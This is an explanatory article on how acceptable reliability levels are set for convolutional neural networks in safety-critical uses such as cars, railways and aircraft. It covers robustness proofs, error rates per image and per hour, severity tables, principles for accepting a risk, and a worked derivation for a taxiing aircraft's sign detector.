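# Acceptable reliability levels for convolutional neural networks and how they are chosen

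## Why a convolutional network is given a reliability target

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a trained program that classifies images by passing them through layers of learned local filters. Engineers use CNNs to find signs and people in images from vehicle cameras, obstacles on railway lines and disease in photographs of the retina. Every CNN makes mistakes, so the people who rely on it have to decide how often it may be wrong, in what way and under what conditions. A reliability target expresses that decision as the highest probability of a stated failure that they accept under stated conditions of use.

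Safety engineers have long used numerical reliability targets because, as Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, they cannot guarantee that no harm will ever occur. Software is usually treated differently. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) explains that the prevailing guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Developers instead follow a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, which is stricter where a failure would do more harm. A CNN is also software, but this process requires a complete specification of the correct output, which nobody has for a CNN.

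### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. The network's first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. For each filter, the network takes a patch of the image, multiplies each number in it by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this across the whole image and stores the results. A result is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. The network then applies a simple function to each result, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to these results, so later layers respond to larger and more complex arrangements of edges and textures.

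The network ends with one score for each possible label. A function called softmax commonly turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the label with the highest number is the output (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). Softmax does not guarantee that labels given a value of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten, even though the numbers look like probabilities.

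A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many labelled example images until the network's labels mostly agree with the human ones. Nobody sets the weights by hand or has to define what a pedestrian is. A network can have a great many weights, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

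### No specification for "pedestrian"

That missing definition is a problem for a safety engineer. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers have fully specified what a component must do and can check each stage of the work against the specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that there may be no such specification for recognizing a pedestrian. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and people grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. A rule in terms of pixels would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a man in a rain cape carrying a ladder, but exclude the life-size figure on a bus shelter poster. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that we would probably not need the network if we could write the rule down.

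A list of example images cannot replace the rule, because there are too many possible images. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) calculate that there are more than 10^6,000,000 different colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Most of them look like noise, but a conservative lower bound on the number a camera could take is 10^400. A training set contains only a tiny fraction of these. Salay and colleagues argue that it is also not a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the remaining images.

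Developers can write a partial specification for the component. They can require it to identify pedestrians, specify which kinds of scene the training data must cover, and discard some false detections using the fact that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. These requirements are useful, but they do not determine the correct label for a given image. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that nobody can fully verify perception that cannot be fully specified.

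Specifying what a convolutional network must do is hard more because its inputs are pixels than because it is a neural network. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has only five inputs, each describing the state of the aircraft. Engineers could therefore write down ten required properties in terms of those inputs, and verification programs can check them over whole ranges of values. A single pixel has no comparable meaning, so the requirements for an image network can't easily be written in terms of its inputs.

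### What a proof can establish

For image classifiers, researchers mostly prove something more modest, called local robustness. Take an image x and a small distance ε. In the definition used in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the network is locally robust at x if

for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: label(x′) = label(x).

Under the usual measure of distance, the condition on x′ means that every colour value in every pixel is within ε of its original value. A program called a verifier searches for either a proof that covers every image in this region or a counterexample inside it.

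In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, one CNN that its developers had trained specifically to make proofs easier labelled 83.54% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly. With ε at 2/255, or two steps on the 256-step scale of colour values, the verifier could prove that the label was correct and unchanging for 66.04% of the photographs. It ran out of time on another 6.58%, after 1,000 seconds on each photograph. By subtraction, about 11% of the photographs received a correct label that some barely visible change would overturn. A CNN trained for a radius four times as large labelled only 57.19% correctly, and the label could be proved correct and unchanging for 35.49%. In a different benchmark, the regions cover movements of a camera indoors, and the radius can be as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

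Better verifiers will improve some of these figures, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Rounding adds another difficulty because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary may change classification depending on the details of execution.

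A faster verifier would still leave the main gap, which is that robustness measures whether a network's outputs agree with one another, not whether they are correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. The competition's figures use human labels on the test photographs to check correctness, but people can only label images they already have, and a new image on the road will almost never lie within two colour steps of one of those. Kaindl and Kramer accordingly object to research that claims "safety verification" of deep networks when it deals with a kind of robustness. Their objection seems right, because a robustness proof is good evidence about small disturbances such as sensor noise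 but doesn't show how often the network will be wrong in use.

### Where the probability comes from

A finished network has a failure probability, and so can be given a reliability target, even though its weights no longer change and it always returns the same label for the same image. Pai accepts that such a network is deterministic and calls its errors systematic. But the network is right about some images and wrong about others, and nobody knows exactly which image the camera will deliver next, so the next output is wrong with a certain probability.

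To make this exact, one needs the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the network will meet in use. The probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is then the chance that the network misclassifies the next input drawn from that profile. Dong and colleagues define it as an integral over all inputs, which for a finite set of possible images reduces to a weighted sum:

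pmi = Σ OP(x) · I(x), summed over all possible images x.

Here OP(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a camera could deliver only three images, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network misclassifies only the third. Its pmi is 0.1. If the camera is moved to a place where the same images have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the pmi rises to 0.4, although the network's weights have not changed. Kaindl and Kramer give the more realistic example of a Californian highway and an old Italian city, and compare the effect to hardware that fails more often at some temperatures than at others.

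The reply to the objection works, but it commits the engineer to specifying an operational profile. A failure probability depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself, so without a profile the figure has no definite meaning. The definition also treats successive inputs as independent, which video frames are not. With 10^400 possible images, nobody can compute the sum over all of them, so testers have to estimate pmi from a sample.

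The formula does not involve filters, so the reasoning about targets applies to vision transformers as well as CNNs. Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. In 2026 both kinds of network are in use. The competition's benchmarks include both, though they are weak evidence of what industry deploys.

### The parts of a usable target

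A usable reliability target for a CNN specifies what counts as a failure, the conditions, the unit over which failures are counted, the accepted probability of failure, and the confidence with which a test must support the claim. "The network shall be 99% reliable" cannot be tested because it gives only a probability. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in the car industry, defines reliability in terms of required functions, a period of time, specified environments and a desired confidence, which covers nearly everything missing from that statement.

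In Pai's example, a camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a CNN that looks for No Entry signs so that the system can warn the crew. Pai requires the average probability of failing to detect such a sign to be less than 0.0002 per taxi operation, where a failure means that the system does not confirm the sign. This number would mean little without its conditions, which include a working camera, uncorrupted images and no other objects that look like the sign. The accepted probability comes from a judgement about the risk of the whole aircraft function.

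Confidence is separate from the accepted probability. A poor network can pass a short test by luck. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore want every measured accuracy to be reported with a margin of uncertainty, such as 93.5 ± 0.2%, and note that deep learning papers do not routinely include one.

Failure also needs a careful definition. Pai counts every incorrect output as a failure, while Kaindl and Kramer call a wrong output an error and reserve "failure" for when the component can no longer do its job. Errors also differ in their consequences. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic light classifier, where labelling a red light green is dangerous but the opposite mistake only reduces performance.

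For a detector, the basic division is between two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the network reports nothing although the object or disease is present. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it reports an object or disease that is absent. Here are invented counts for 1,000 images:

| | Network reports a pedestrian | Network reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
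| Pedestrian present | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Pedestrian absent | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of present cases that the network detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of absent cases that it correctly clears, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The network is wrong on 55 of the 1,000 images, so if the images are typical of use, its pmi is about 0.055.

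That single figure can hide missed pedestrians, the error that matters most. A program that never reported a pedestrian would be right on 900 of these images but have a sensitivity of zero. This problem is worse when pedestrians are rare. If only one image in 1,000 contained a pedestrian, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the pmi would be about 0.0501, nearly all of it from false alarms. If sensitivity then fell from 90% to 50%, the pmi would rise only to about 0.0505. A target for a detector should therefore limit misses and false alarms separately.

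### Why the unit matters

An error rate of one in 100 million images sounds excellent. A camera that delivers 30 images a second, however, produces 108,000 images an hour, and at that pace 100 million images pass in about 926 hours, or 39 days of continuous running. The conversion is a multiplication:

errors per hour = errors per image × images per second × 3,600.

With this camera, the network would make about 0.001 errors per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of 10^-8 failures per driving hour. If every wrong label counted as a vehicle failure, the network's failure rate would be about 100,000 times that limit. To meet the limit, it would have to mislabel fewer than one in ten trillion images.

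Standards also distinguish between failures per use and failures per hour. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines four grades of required safety, called safety integrity levels. For the strictest level, Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of 10^-4 failures per use for equipment used infrequently and 10^-8 failures per hour for equipment in continuous operation. Anyone who quotes only the exponent, without the unit, can be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

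The multiplication gives an average and does not show how the errors are spread over time. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. The same error rate of one image in 100 million could mean a single bad frame every 926 hours, which might have no effect on braking, or 30 bad frames in a row about every 27,800 hours. Those 30 frames last a full second, in which a car at city speed travels more than ten metres.

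For this reason, a reliability target should be stated in the unit in which harm occurs. For a driver that unit is an encounter with a pedestrian, and for a clinic it is a patient, who may have several photographs taken. In Pai's aircraft example, a limit of 0.0002 misses per taxi operation corresponds to a limit of 0.1 misses per image, because the system looks at twelve images before it decides whether a sign is there. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore still meet the limit per operation, provided that errors are independent from image to image, as Pai assumes.

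## Where the target for the whole system comes from

Pai's limit of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation starts from a judgement about how much harm a lost warning would do. If the system fails to warn the crew about a restricted area, the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection, so Pai uses a severity rating of "minor". A more dangerous failure would need a far lower system target. Engineers usually take these targets from a table that gives an accepted failure rate for each degree of harm.

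### Severity tables

Aviation regulators distinguish four classes of failure that affect safety. The usual limits for large aeroplanes are:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort, or a little more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or some injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10^-7 |
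| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

One failure in a billion flight hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators derived this limit from accident statistics and an assumed number of possible failures. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. New aircraft were to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most 10^-7 serious accidents per flight hour. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of 10^-9. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit for each would be ten times lower. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite 10^-7 for the aircraft and 10^-9 for each key component.

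In many other industries, engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of failure rates:

| SIL | Used infrequently: failures per use | In continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

A risk analysis determines which level a function needs. Suppose an accident would happen once every ten years without protection, and the operator accepts one every 5,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 500 uses, a probability of 0.002, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

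Under ISO 26262, car makers grade hazards by their severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether a driver could still control it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied this method to networks that interpret camera images. They judged that a driver might regain control after the network reported an obstacle that was not there, but that no driver could intervene in time if the network responded too slowly for the car to brake.

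All these tables reflect an earlier decision about how much harm is acceptable. Dong and colleagues argue that existing standards do not fit systems with learned components, and that there is not yet a commonly accepted way to certify them. Developers then have to justify the accepted risk themselves, and they can borrow principles from other fields of safety regulation.

### Four principles for accepting a risk

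UK law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing each risk until further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieves. Operators often weigh cost against risk in this way between two limits, a maximum tolerable risk and a target. For workers in large industrial plants in the UK, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a maximum of 10^-3 deaths per year and a target of 10^-6.

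ALARP is hard to apply to a CNN because developers seldom know in advance how many errors another million training images would remove. It also doesn't give them a numerical target at the start of a project, when they need one to choose cameras and plan tests.

French railway law requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing systems. Since the comparison covers total risk, a driverless train could be worse than a human driver at spotting fallen trees if it were sufficiently better at obeying signals. The principle is convenient when good accident records exist, but it can't set a target for a machine without a predecessor. It also permits a new system to be as dangerous as the existing one.

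Minimum endogenous mortality compares the risk from a machine with the risk of death from natural causes in the age group where that risk is lowest. The figures that railway engineers usually quote start from 2 × 10^-4 deaths per person per year, the rate for children between 5 and 15. They assume that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allow each system one twentieth of that rate:

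2 × 10^-4 ÷ 20 = 10^-5 deaths per person per year.

For a passenger who spends 500 hours a year on trains, this comes to 2 × 10^-8 per hour on board. The calculation needs no accident records from a similar machine, which makes it attractive for new technology. But the number 20 is a convention, and the limit applies to each individual regardless of how many people use the system. A system with a million users could kill ten people a year and still meet the limit.

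In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can often bring it to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so nobody has to decide afresh what level of risk is acceptable. A network that takes over a doctor's judgement may have no earlier device to be compared with. Small losses can also add up. If each new device could be half a percentage point less sensitive than the last and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall by five points over ten generations.

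ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, lists the first three of these principles as acceptable rationales and adds a "positive risk balance", meaning that a system should prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that each of these rationales requires a benchmark. The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of principle, because two engineers who both want a machine to be "as safe as today" will set different targets if one counts all collisions and the other counts only fatal ones.

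### From accepted harm to accepted behaviour

ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed but whose sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. In its example, an automatic emergency braking system detects an obstacle that is not there, so the car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind may run into it.

In the example, unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. An engineer finds the average distance between these collisions by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The engineer can then add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues observe that the comparison is too strict in one respect, because unnecessary braking does not always cause a collision, and too lenient in another, because emergency braking systems cannot prevent every rear-end collision that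 humans cause.

The standard offers a way to correct the excess strictness. Unnecessary braking causes severe injury only if the car is in a situation where it can do harm, nobody manages to avoid the collision, and the collision is severe. So the accepted rate of the behaviour is the accepted rate of harm divided by the probabilities of these steps:

R = A ÷ (P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(severe injury)).

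Here A is the accepted rate of severe injury, and R is the accepted rate of unnecessary braking. P(exposure) is the probability that unnecessary braking happens in a situation where it can do harm. P(loss of control) is the probability that nobody can then avoid the collision, and P(severe injury) is the probability that such a collision injures someone severely.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose society accepts 10^-8 severe injuries per driving hour from unnecessary braking. Another vehicle is close behind in one case in five, its driver cannot avoid a collision in one of 20 such cases, and one collision in 50 causes a severe injury:

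R = 10^-8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 5 × 10^-5 per hour.

The car may brake unnecessarily once in 20,000 hours. This is 5,000 times the accepted injury rate, so the requirement is much easier to test. But if the car drives mainly in dense traffic, where another vehicle is close behind in four cases out of five, the accepted rate of unnecessary braking falls to once in 80,000 hours.

The formula has no margin for error in the three probabilities. If each is really twice as high as the engineer estimated, the car will cause eight times the accepted number of injuries. Betschinske and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. If several can lead to the same injury, they have to share the accepted rate. A car that drives itself all the time also influences which situations it gets into. A hesitant car, for instance, may have more vehicles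 following closely, so the developers cannot simply take the probability of exposure from ordinary traffic.

For missed objects, ISO 21448 also treats the rate of misses as the rate of encounters multiplied by the probability of a miss per encounter. This turns an accepted rate per hour into a probability per encounter, which is much closer to something one can measure on a detector. Suppose, again for illustration, that the accepted rate of failing to brake for a pedestrian is 10^-6 per hour and that somebody steps into the car's path once in 100 hours. The system may then miss one such pedestrian in 10,000. Developers can estimate the two factors from different data. If they establish each with 97.5% confidence, they can have at least 95% confidence in the product.

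### Human performance as a benchmark

Dong and colleagues think that average human performance is a promising basis for the targets of many systems with learned components. They cite studies in which the target for self-driving cars is to be as safe as human drivers, or 100 times safer, measured in deaths per mile, and one that compares diagnostic software with doctors. Even when people agree to base the target on human performance, their targets can therefore differ by a factor of 100.

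Which human driver to use as the benchmark is an open question. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted, and many would object to a machine that merely matched it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers instead to "careful and competent" drivers. This may change the target only modestly. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the distance and caused 30% of the deaths, leaving them out would lower the death rate per mile by about 29%, which is meaningful but small compared with a factor of 100. A careful driver's death rate is also harder to measure, because accident statistics do not record who was being careful.

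The choice of task makes a larger difference, as research on train drivers shows. An EU regulation on railway risk allows authorities to approve a new system by comparing it with an existing one that has similar functions and operating conditions. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the existing system. A camera system takes over only some of the driver's functions, so each of these needs its own comparison. The most difficult is detecting obstacles, and little data has been published on how well drivers do it, partly because railway operators are reluctant to release incident records.

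Estimates of human ability vary widely in the data that Tagiew and Balaji collected. In accident records from one European region, drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only about 12% in all conditions. These figures would make a poor target for the camera alone because they cover everything from seeing an obstacle to stopping the train, and a driver who sees an obstacle may still be unable to stop in time. If a camera system recognized obstacles much earlier than a driver does, it could avoid 12% of collisions while missing most obstacles.

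Detection distance is closer to what the network does, but it varies widely with conditions. In German field experiments, people detected a rectangle of 0.4 square metres at a median distance of more than 750 metres by day. At night, with the same contrast, the distance was 60 metres, which a train at 160 km/h covers in less than 1.5 seconds. A requirement to match human performance would therefore be demanding in daylight but require almost nothing of the network at night.

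Tagiew and Balaji therefore published new measurements from two simulators. Qualified drivers had to sound the horn when they saw a coloured cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, that appeared on or near the track about 800 metres ahead. The 43 participants produced 711 measurements at three speeds and two levels of contrast. The cleaned data include reaction times but not how many cubes drivers missed, so nobody can yet derive a human miss probability from them. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, and saw several within about half an hour. They would probably be less alert on a real line, where obstacles are rare.

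For a robot that inspects underwater pipelines and cables, Dong and colleagues wanted to base the target on the performance of the human divers and remote operators who would previously have done the work. They concluded that a lack of records could prevent this, and urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them. Until such records exist, a developer can measure people's performance in a simulator, as the railway researchers did, or estimate the risk directly from the possible consequences. Either is better than claiming human-level safety without data on human performance.

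### Image changes that people tolerate

The human benchmark can also be used without accident statistics. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if a change to an image does not affect what people recognize in it, it should not affect what a network recognizes either. A driver can still identify a car through a frosted windscreen or in poor light, though both alter the image far more than the barely visible changes that local robustness proofs cover.

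The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. They measured each alteration on a scale from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, for the loss of all visual information. About 2,000 people recruited online saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. Each kind of alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The researchers then looked for the point on the scale where human performance became significantly worse.

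For frost, people's accuracy held up to 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91. Altered colours affected them much sooner, at 0.48, while blur had little effect on accuracy until 0.98. (For brightness, the paper gives an accuracy threshold of 0.80 in the text and 0.87 in its table.) Within the range that people tolerate, as set by each threshold, a network must be at least as accurate as it is on the originals, and it must keep its labels as consistently as it does under the slightest alterations.

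None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the shortfall varied. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% accuracy with added noise, while another network, tested on a set of very small images, fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed. Some networks did slightly better than required on consistency, but not by enough to rule out chance.

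This method gives engineers something they can check automatically, which is much better than asking for "robustness" without saying to what. However, it is not a full reliability target, because it limits how much worse a network may become and not how often it may be wrong. In one small example from the paper, ResNet-50 classifies only about a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, and still passes the accuracy requirement. An absolute limit on errors still has to come from an accepted level of risk.

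The thresholds are also specific to the set of images used. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 on ordinary photographs but only up to 0.61 on very small ones. Because the method tests for a statistically significant drop, a larger experiment could detect a smaller drop and so produce a lower threshold.

In a later study from the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared people with CNNs and vision transformers over the whole scale, from the original image to complete distortion. The study used 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of alteration and 16 categories of object. They calculated the share of average human performance each network reached, without letting a lead at one level of distortion offset a deficit at another. No network matched people over the full range, although a few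 were slightly better at certain levels. The result describes the networks of 2024 and gives every level of distortion equal weight. Mild distortions might be far more common than severe ones in use, and Shen and colleagues note that other weightings may suit particular applications, such as those facing heavy snow in the Arctic.

### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

Once aircraft engineers have a system target, they divide it among the hardware components and check that each stays within its share. They assign software a development assurance level instead of a share, and this level sets how strict the software's development process must be.

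A numerical target for a CNN breaks with this custom, but Pai expects regulators to require one in addition to a development assurance level.

There are good reasons to resist setting a numerical target. Unlike a valve, which wears randomly, a network that misreads a particular sign under particular conditions will do so every time those conditions recur. It could meet an average target across 1,000 airports and still miss the same sign at one of them on every visit. Goldman and Tsotsos add that test images are rarely a random sample of what a camera will see, so error rates measured on them are highly unreliable. They would prefer evaluators to examine how a model reaches its decisions. A precise number could also give managers an excuse to relax the development process.

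However, leaving out the network's failure rate causes a worse problem. A CNN has no complete specification to check against, so its developers know that errors will remain after even the most careful work, often enough of them to count in an ordinary test. Without a failure rate for the network, engineers cannot calculate whether the whole system meets its target unless they assume that the network always fails.

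It is sensible to require both, as Pai expects, and to check performance separately for places and conditions where errors might cluster. A number is most useful for failures near the top of the severity table. An engineer can test a claim of one failure in 1,000 hours, but no practical test of a network alone will confirm a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper on machine learning that covers "Level 1" systems, which assist people, and "Level 2" systems, which work with them. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), these form a general framework, and EASA planned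 a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules of each branch of aviation. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

Two committees, G-34 of the engineering society SAE and WG-114 of the European body EUROCAE, are jointly writing the industry's own standard. In 2025 Pai described the industry's guidelines as unfinished and found that the guidance then available did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety target, which performance measures to use, or what values to accept.

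## From a system target to an error rate per image

Pai's derivation for the taxiing aircraft supplies this missing step in one simple case, going from an accepted failure rate for a warning function to a miss rate that testers can measure on images. Developers can easily leave this step unfinished. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus work through a hypothetical CNN that locates the aircraft to be refuelled in images from a tanker's cameras. They require that its failures have no more than minor effects, but their accuracy requirement has a placeholder instead of a number.

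### From the warning to the network

Pai's CNN is part of an emergency braking system that can warn the crew or brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning. A failed warning counts as a minor failure, so the system target is at most 10^-3 failures per flight hour.

Pai divides this target using a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. If any one of several unlikely causes is enough to produce the event, the probability of the event is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities. The engineer can then give each cause a share of the target.

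Here the event at the top is a malfunction of the alert. It can come from the flight warning system, from the controller that decides when to send an alert, or from the component containing the CNN, which tells the controller whether there is a sign. Random hardware failures have their own branch. Pai follows custom in leaving out errors in ordinary software, but includes the CNN's errors and assigns them a probability. The system has no backup, so a fault in any part of the chain disables the warning. Pai regards this as the least favourable design, and it makes the limit on the network's errors stricter than it would be with a backup.

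The numbers come from an earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They gave missed signs a share of 4 × 10^-4 per flight. If the target of 10^-3 per hour applies throughout a four-hour flight, the average duration they assumed, this share is a tenth of the total. They also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so they halved it:

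4 × 10^-4 ÷ 2 = 2 × 10^-4.

Pai calls the result a limit per flight in some places and per taxi operation in others. An aircraft taxis twice per flight, so if it meets one sign each time, the limit per taxi operation is also the limit per sign. On routes with eight signs per flight, the limit per sign would have to fall to 5 × 10^-5.

The limit also depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes several versions of an earlier system for recognizing airport signs. One only informs the pilots, so its failures are minor. Another contributes directly to autonomous control of the aircraft and might have to be developed to one of the two strictest levels. An error rate acceptable in the first version could therefore be far too high in the second.

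### Six detections out of twelve

The CNN produces a result for each image, but the crew needs one decision per sign. A short program therefore collects the network's results for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least six are detections, in any order.

The number 12 depends on how far the aircraft travels before it stops. Pai gives the inputs but doesn't repeat the full derivation, so the following calculation is rough. The system looks for signs up to 85 metres ahead, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. It covers about 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network. Twelve images in that time would mean about ten images a second.

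The system misses a sign if seven or more of the 12 images are misses. Let p be the probability of a miss on one image, and suppose that errors are independent from image to image. The probability that seven particular images are misses and the other five are detections is then p^7 · (1 − p)^5. There are 792 ways to choose which seven images are the misses, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 times as large. Adding the corresponding probabilities for eight to 12 misses gives the binomial formula:

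P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7, 8, …, 12.

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.

With a miss rate of 10%, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 4.7 × 10^-5. The other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10^-5, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be acceptable, because it misses an average of 1.2 of the 12 images of a sign, and the warning fails only if it misses seven or more.

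The probability of missing a sign rises steeply with the miss rate per image:

| Miss rate per image | Missed signs per taxi operation | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10^-7 | 1/400 |
| 10% | 5 × 10^-5 | 1/4 |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10^-4 | at the limit |
| 15% | 7 × 10^-4 | 3.4 times |
| 20% | 4 × 10^-3 | 20 times |

Pai limits the network's true miss rate to 12.4% and the measured rate to 10%. The difference leaves room for error, because a test only estimates the true rate. Pai uses this difference to calculate how many independent samples a test needs.

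Pai also limits the share of misses among the 12 images of a single sign to 18.7%, the average plus one standard deviation. This limit is hard to apply literally because three misses out of 12 would exceed it. A network with independent errors and a miss rate of 10% would miss three or more images on about 11% of signs, even though the system would still confirm nearly all of them. The figure would work better as a warning value for monitoring than as a strict requirement.

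The number of detections needed for confirmation is also a design choice. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17% of images if the system required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven.

### The earlier figure of 19%

According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. They calculated this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur when there is no fixed maximum. Pai objects that they gave little justification for using it, although they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. The binomial is the natural choice because there are exactly 12 images.

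Putting their threshold and miss rate into the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10^-4 missed signs, twice the limit. Most of the difference between 19% and 12.4% comes from the lower threshold, since requiring only five detections permits a miss rate of about 17%. The Poisson distribution does not obviously explain the rest. For the same average number of misses, it gives a higher probability of eight or more misses than the binomial does, so using it should have led to a lower permitted miss rate.

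Pai also corrects the fault tree. The earlier study counted an unnecessary alert as a malfunction but a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai points out that an alert can fail to appear while the braking and warning systems are both available. This happens when a CNN misses a sign, because no equipment has broken down. In the new tree, missing alerts therefore count as malfunctions. Pai keeps the old numbers to make comparison easier, so this correction does not change the limit of 2 × 10^-4.

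Pai also makes a smaller change, moving the program that counts detections from the braking controller, where Dmitriev and colleagues had put it, into the same component as the CNN. Pai renames the program's work from tracking to detection confirmation. This division is sensible because the acceptable miss rate depends on how the system combines the results.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula holds only if errors are independent, but errors in video tend to carry over from one frame to the next. Here the camera takes all 12 images in little more than a second, in the same light. Pai's CNN has no memory, but if low sun washes out the sign in one image, it will probably do the same in the next. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, likewise treat observations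 at successive moments as dependent, and add that errors often vary with what the vehicle is doing, for example when images blur at high speed.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, so they are no more useful than one image. The system then misses the sign in 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network still misses 10% of images and so meets the per-image requirement.

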